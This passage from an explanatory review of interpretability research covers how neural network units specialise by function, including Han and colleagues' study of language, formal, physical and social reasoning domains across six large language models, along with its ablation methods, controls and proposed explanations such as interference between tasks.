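Zhang and colleagues then asked whether units with the same function belong together. Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, so it already has groups. T5 does not, so they used an existing method to divide its units into groups according to correlations among them. These are the shares of groups in T5 that held significantly more of the selected units than chance would predict:

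| Network | Grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Random | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained | Random | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained | By correlation | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

Even random groups in the trained network often passed the test, because a unit that is good at one problem tends to be good at similar ones, and the test treats each problem as independent. The fair comparison is therefore between the last two rows, which differ greatly for facts and tasks but modestly for word senses.

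Adding noise to the 10% of groups most useful for tasks, in the last four layers, cut average accuracy by nearly 30% and left T5 close to guessing. But it also harmed tasks that weren't used to choose the groups, and Zhang and colleagues did not check whether T5 could still recognise facts or word senses. The result shows that the groups are important, but they may not be important only for tasks.

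The groups of correlated units took on their functions early. The ranking of groups by how well they predicted each answer had largely settled after about 15% of pretraining, compared with about 75% for single units. The smaller fluctuations that come from averaging over many units can't fully explain this difference, because random groups also settled later than the correlated ones.

### Four domains in six large models

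The most extensive evidence comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which studied six models from four families, with 24 billion to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks. The tasks fall into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

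Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every hidden unit in the model's feedforward layers, Han and colleagues calculated

(activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the unit's activity. Suppose a unit's activity is 3 on the original and 1 on the alternative. With a gradient of 0.5, its score is 1. With a gradient of 0, its score is 0, because the unit detects the difference but does not affect the answer. Han and colleagues added up the scores over all the problems in a task and selected the top 0.1% of units, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 units per model.

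The overlap between two tasks is the number of units they share divided by the number selected for either task. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, these figures would correspond to about 300 and 76 shared units out of the 1,311 selected for each task. Clustering the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, largely recovered the domains.

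Han and colleagues then tested whether the units selected for one task affected another. While the model worked on the second task, they replaced the activity of the selected units with their activity on the alternative version of the same problem. These are the average losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Domain of the selected units | Tasks | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
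|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning. Over all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 between domains. Formal reasoning dominates the first figure because it accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. Some of those pairs consist of very similar tasks, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. If each domain counts equally, the average loss within a domain is 19.1 points.

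The size of these losses also depends on the method. Activity from the alternative version pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues instead set the units to their average activity, which removes information without adding a false signal. The loss then fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points on formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 on physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were smaller, at about 0.6 points. The units therefore have some specialised influence on the answer, but the models can often answer correctly without them.

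Other studies have found a less complete division. Han and colleagues note that in 2025 AlKhamissi and colleagues identified units specialised for language but got mixed results when they looked for ones specialised for reasoning.

### Does selecting units by task guarantee separation?

Choosing the most important units for each task does guarantee some apparent separation. Suppose a network has three units, and removing each one costs this much accuracy:

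| Unit removed | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 3 | 4 points | 6 points |

Unit 1 is the top face unit and unit 3 is the top object unit. Ablating each in turn produces a double dissociation, even though every unit serves both tasks and the units don't form distinct groups. Dobs and colleagues chose and tested filters on the same two tasks, so the direction of their result was predictable. The size of the gap, its growth with depth and its variation between categories are more informative.

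Han and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting units on one task and testing them on another. If the units happened to matter only for the first task, ablating them would not do more damage to other tasks in the same domain. Their result also differs from the phantom specialisation that Bayat Makou and colleagues found, where connections that seemed specific to one kind of input helped almost as much on the others.

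How separate the domains look still depends on how many units the researchers select:

| Units selected per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Loss, same domain | Loss, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

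The overlaps are averages over the six models, and the losses are from Qwen2.5-32B. With 5% of units, overlap within a domain is only 1.4 times overlap between domains. Han and colleagues point out that larger selections overlap more by chance, but two random selections of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the 10.2% overlap between domains is real sharing. Even at 0.1%, where two random selections in the smallest model would share one or two units, tasks in different domains share dozens. The models have a small core of fairly specialised units for each domain and a much larger set of units that contribute to several domains.

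Units can also be selective without training. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled AlexNet's weights and still found units that responded selectively to faces. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes similar findings for units that respond to the number of items in an image. Finding selective units in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training made them specialise, unless an untrained copy has fewer or weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison, but Han and colleagues did not.

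Han and colleagues used GPT-2 as a control instead. This older model has only 124 million weights and can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between domains, but only 1.6 times without the language tasks. The method therefore does not automatically produce the four domains when applied to these tasks. But GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of ability from that of size.

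Similar wording within a domain does not fully explain the overlap either. Grouping the tasks by shared units matched the domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match, while grouping them by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39. However, these controls compared only the prompts, not the answers. Han and colleagues selected units by their activity just before the answer, and all nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, so some of the shared units may help to produce numbers rather than to calculate.

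### Do the same regions return?

The best evidence across seeds comes from the recurrent networks. The 2019 group found similar clusters in independently trained networks. For a given pair of tasks, the balance between shared and specialised units in one network closely matched the average over 20 networks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) also measured this balance in 20 networks, but ablated clusters in only one of them.

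Han and colleagues compared six models with different designs and training data, not repeated runs of one model. Two of these models would agree about 85% of the time on which of two pairs of tasks shares more units. They would agree about 80% of the time on which pair shows more damage to one task when the other task's units are disabled. This agreement is strong, but it concerns the relations between tasks, and single heads and units vary more from seed to seed.

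### Why would units separate?

One explanation for specialisation is that different tasks need different features. This fits the poor performance of object-trained networks on faces, and it would explain why some categories separate more than others. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2019 group's networks all learned the same 20 tasks but had between 2 and 30 clusters. Different features also don't require separate units, since a network can represent features u and v in two shared units, as u + v and u − v, without losing information.

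Han and colleagues suggest that separation prevents interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of people's motives all at once, and these computations could disrupt one another if they shared units. Interference can also occur during learning. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for tasks A and B and η is the learning rate, a small step that improves task A changes the loss on task B by about

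−η g_A·g_B

If the learning rate η is 0.1 and the gradients of tasks A and B for two shared weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2), their dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, so a step that lowers the loss on A raises the loss on B by about 0.3. If each task depends on a different weight, with gradients such as (2, 0) and (0, 2), the dot product is 0 and a step for one task doesn't change the loss on the other.

When the gradients agree, however, their product is positive, and learning one task improves the other. Interference should therefore separate only tasks that conflict. This would fit the recurrent networks, where tasks that shared a step used the same cluster for it.

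The evidence for interference is indirect, because Han and colleagues did not vary it. The networks that learned tasks in sequence are the closest to a test, but they are hard to interpret because protecting old weights may have either removed the need for separate units or forced later tasks to reuse existing ones.

A third possibility is that limited capacity drives specialisation. Béna and Goodman found that small modules specialised more when both received the same inputs, because neither could learn everything. But limited capacity could also reduce specialisation, since sharing units saves space. Han and colleagues' results show no clear trend with model size. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between domains fell from 4.8 in the smaller Qwen model to 4.1 in the larger one, but rose from 3.5 to 4.3 between the smaller and larger Mistral models.

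Brains may also specialise because activating fewer cells saves energy. Han and colleagues argue that this pressure cannot be necessary for specialisation, because language models specialise without being penalised for activity in training. Results from the recurrent networks support this argument, since penalising activity affected the number of clusters much less than the choice of φ did.
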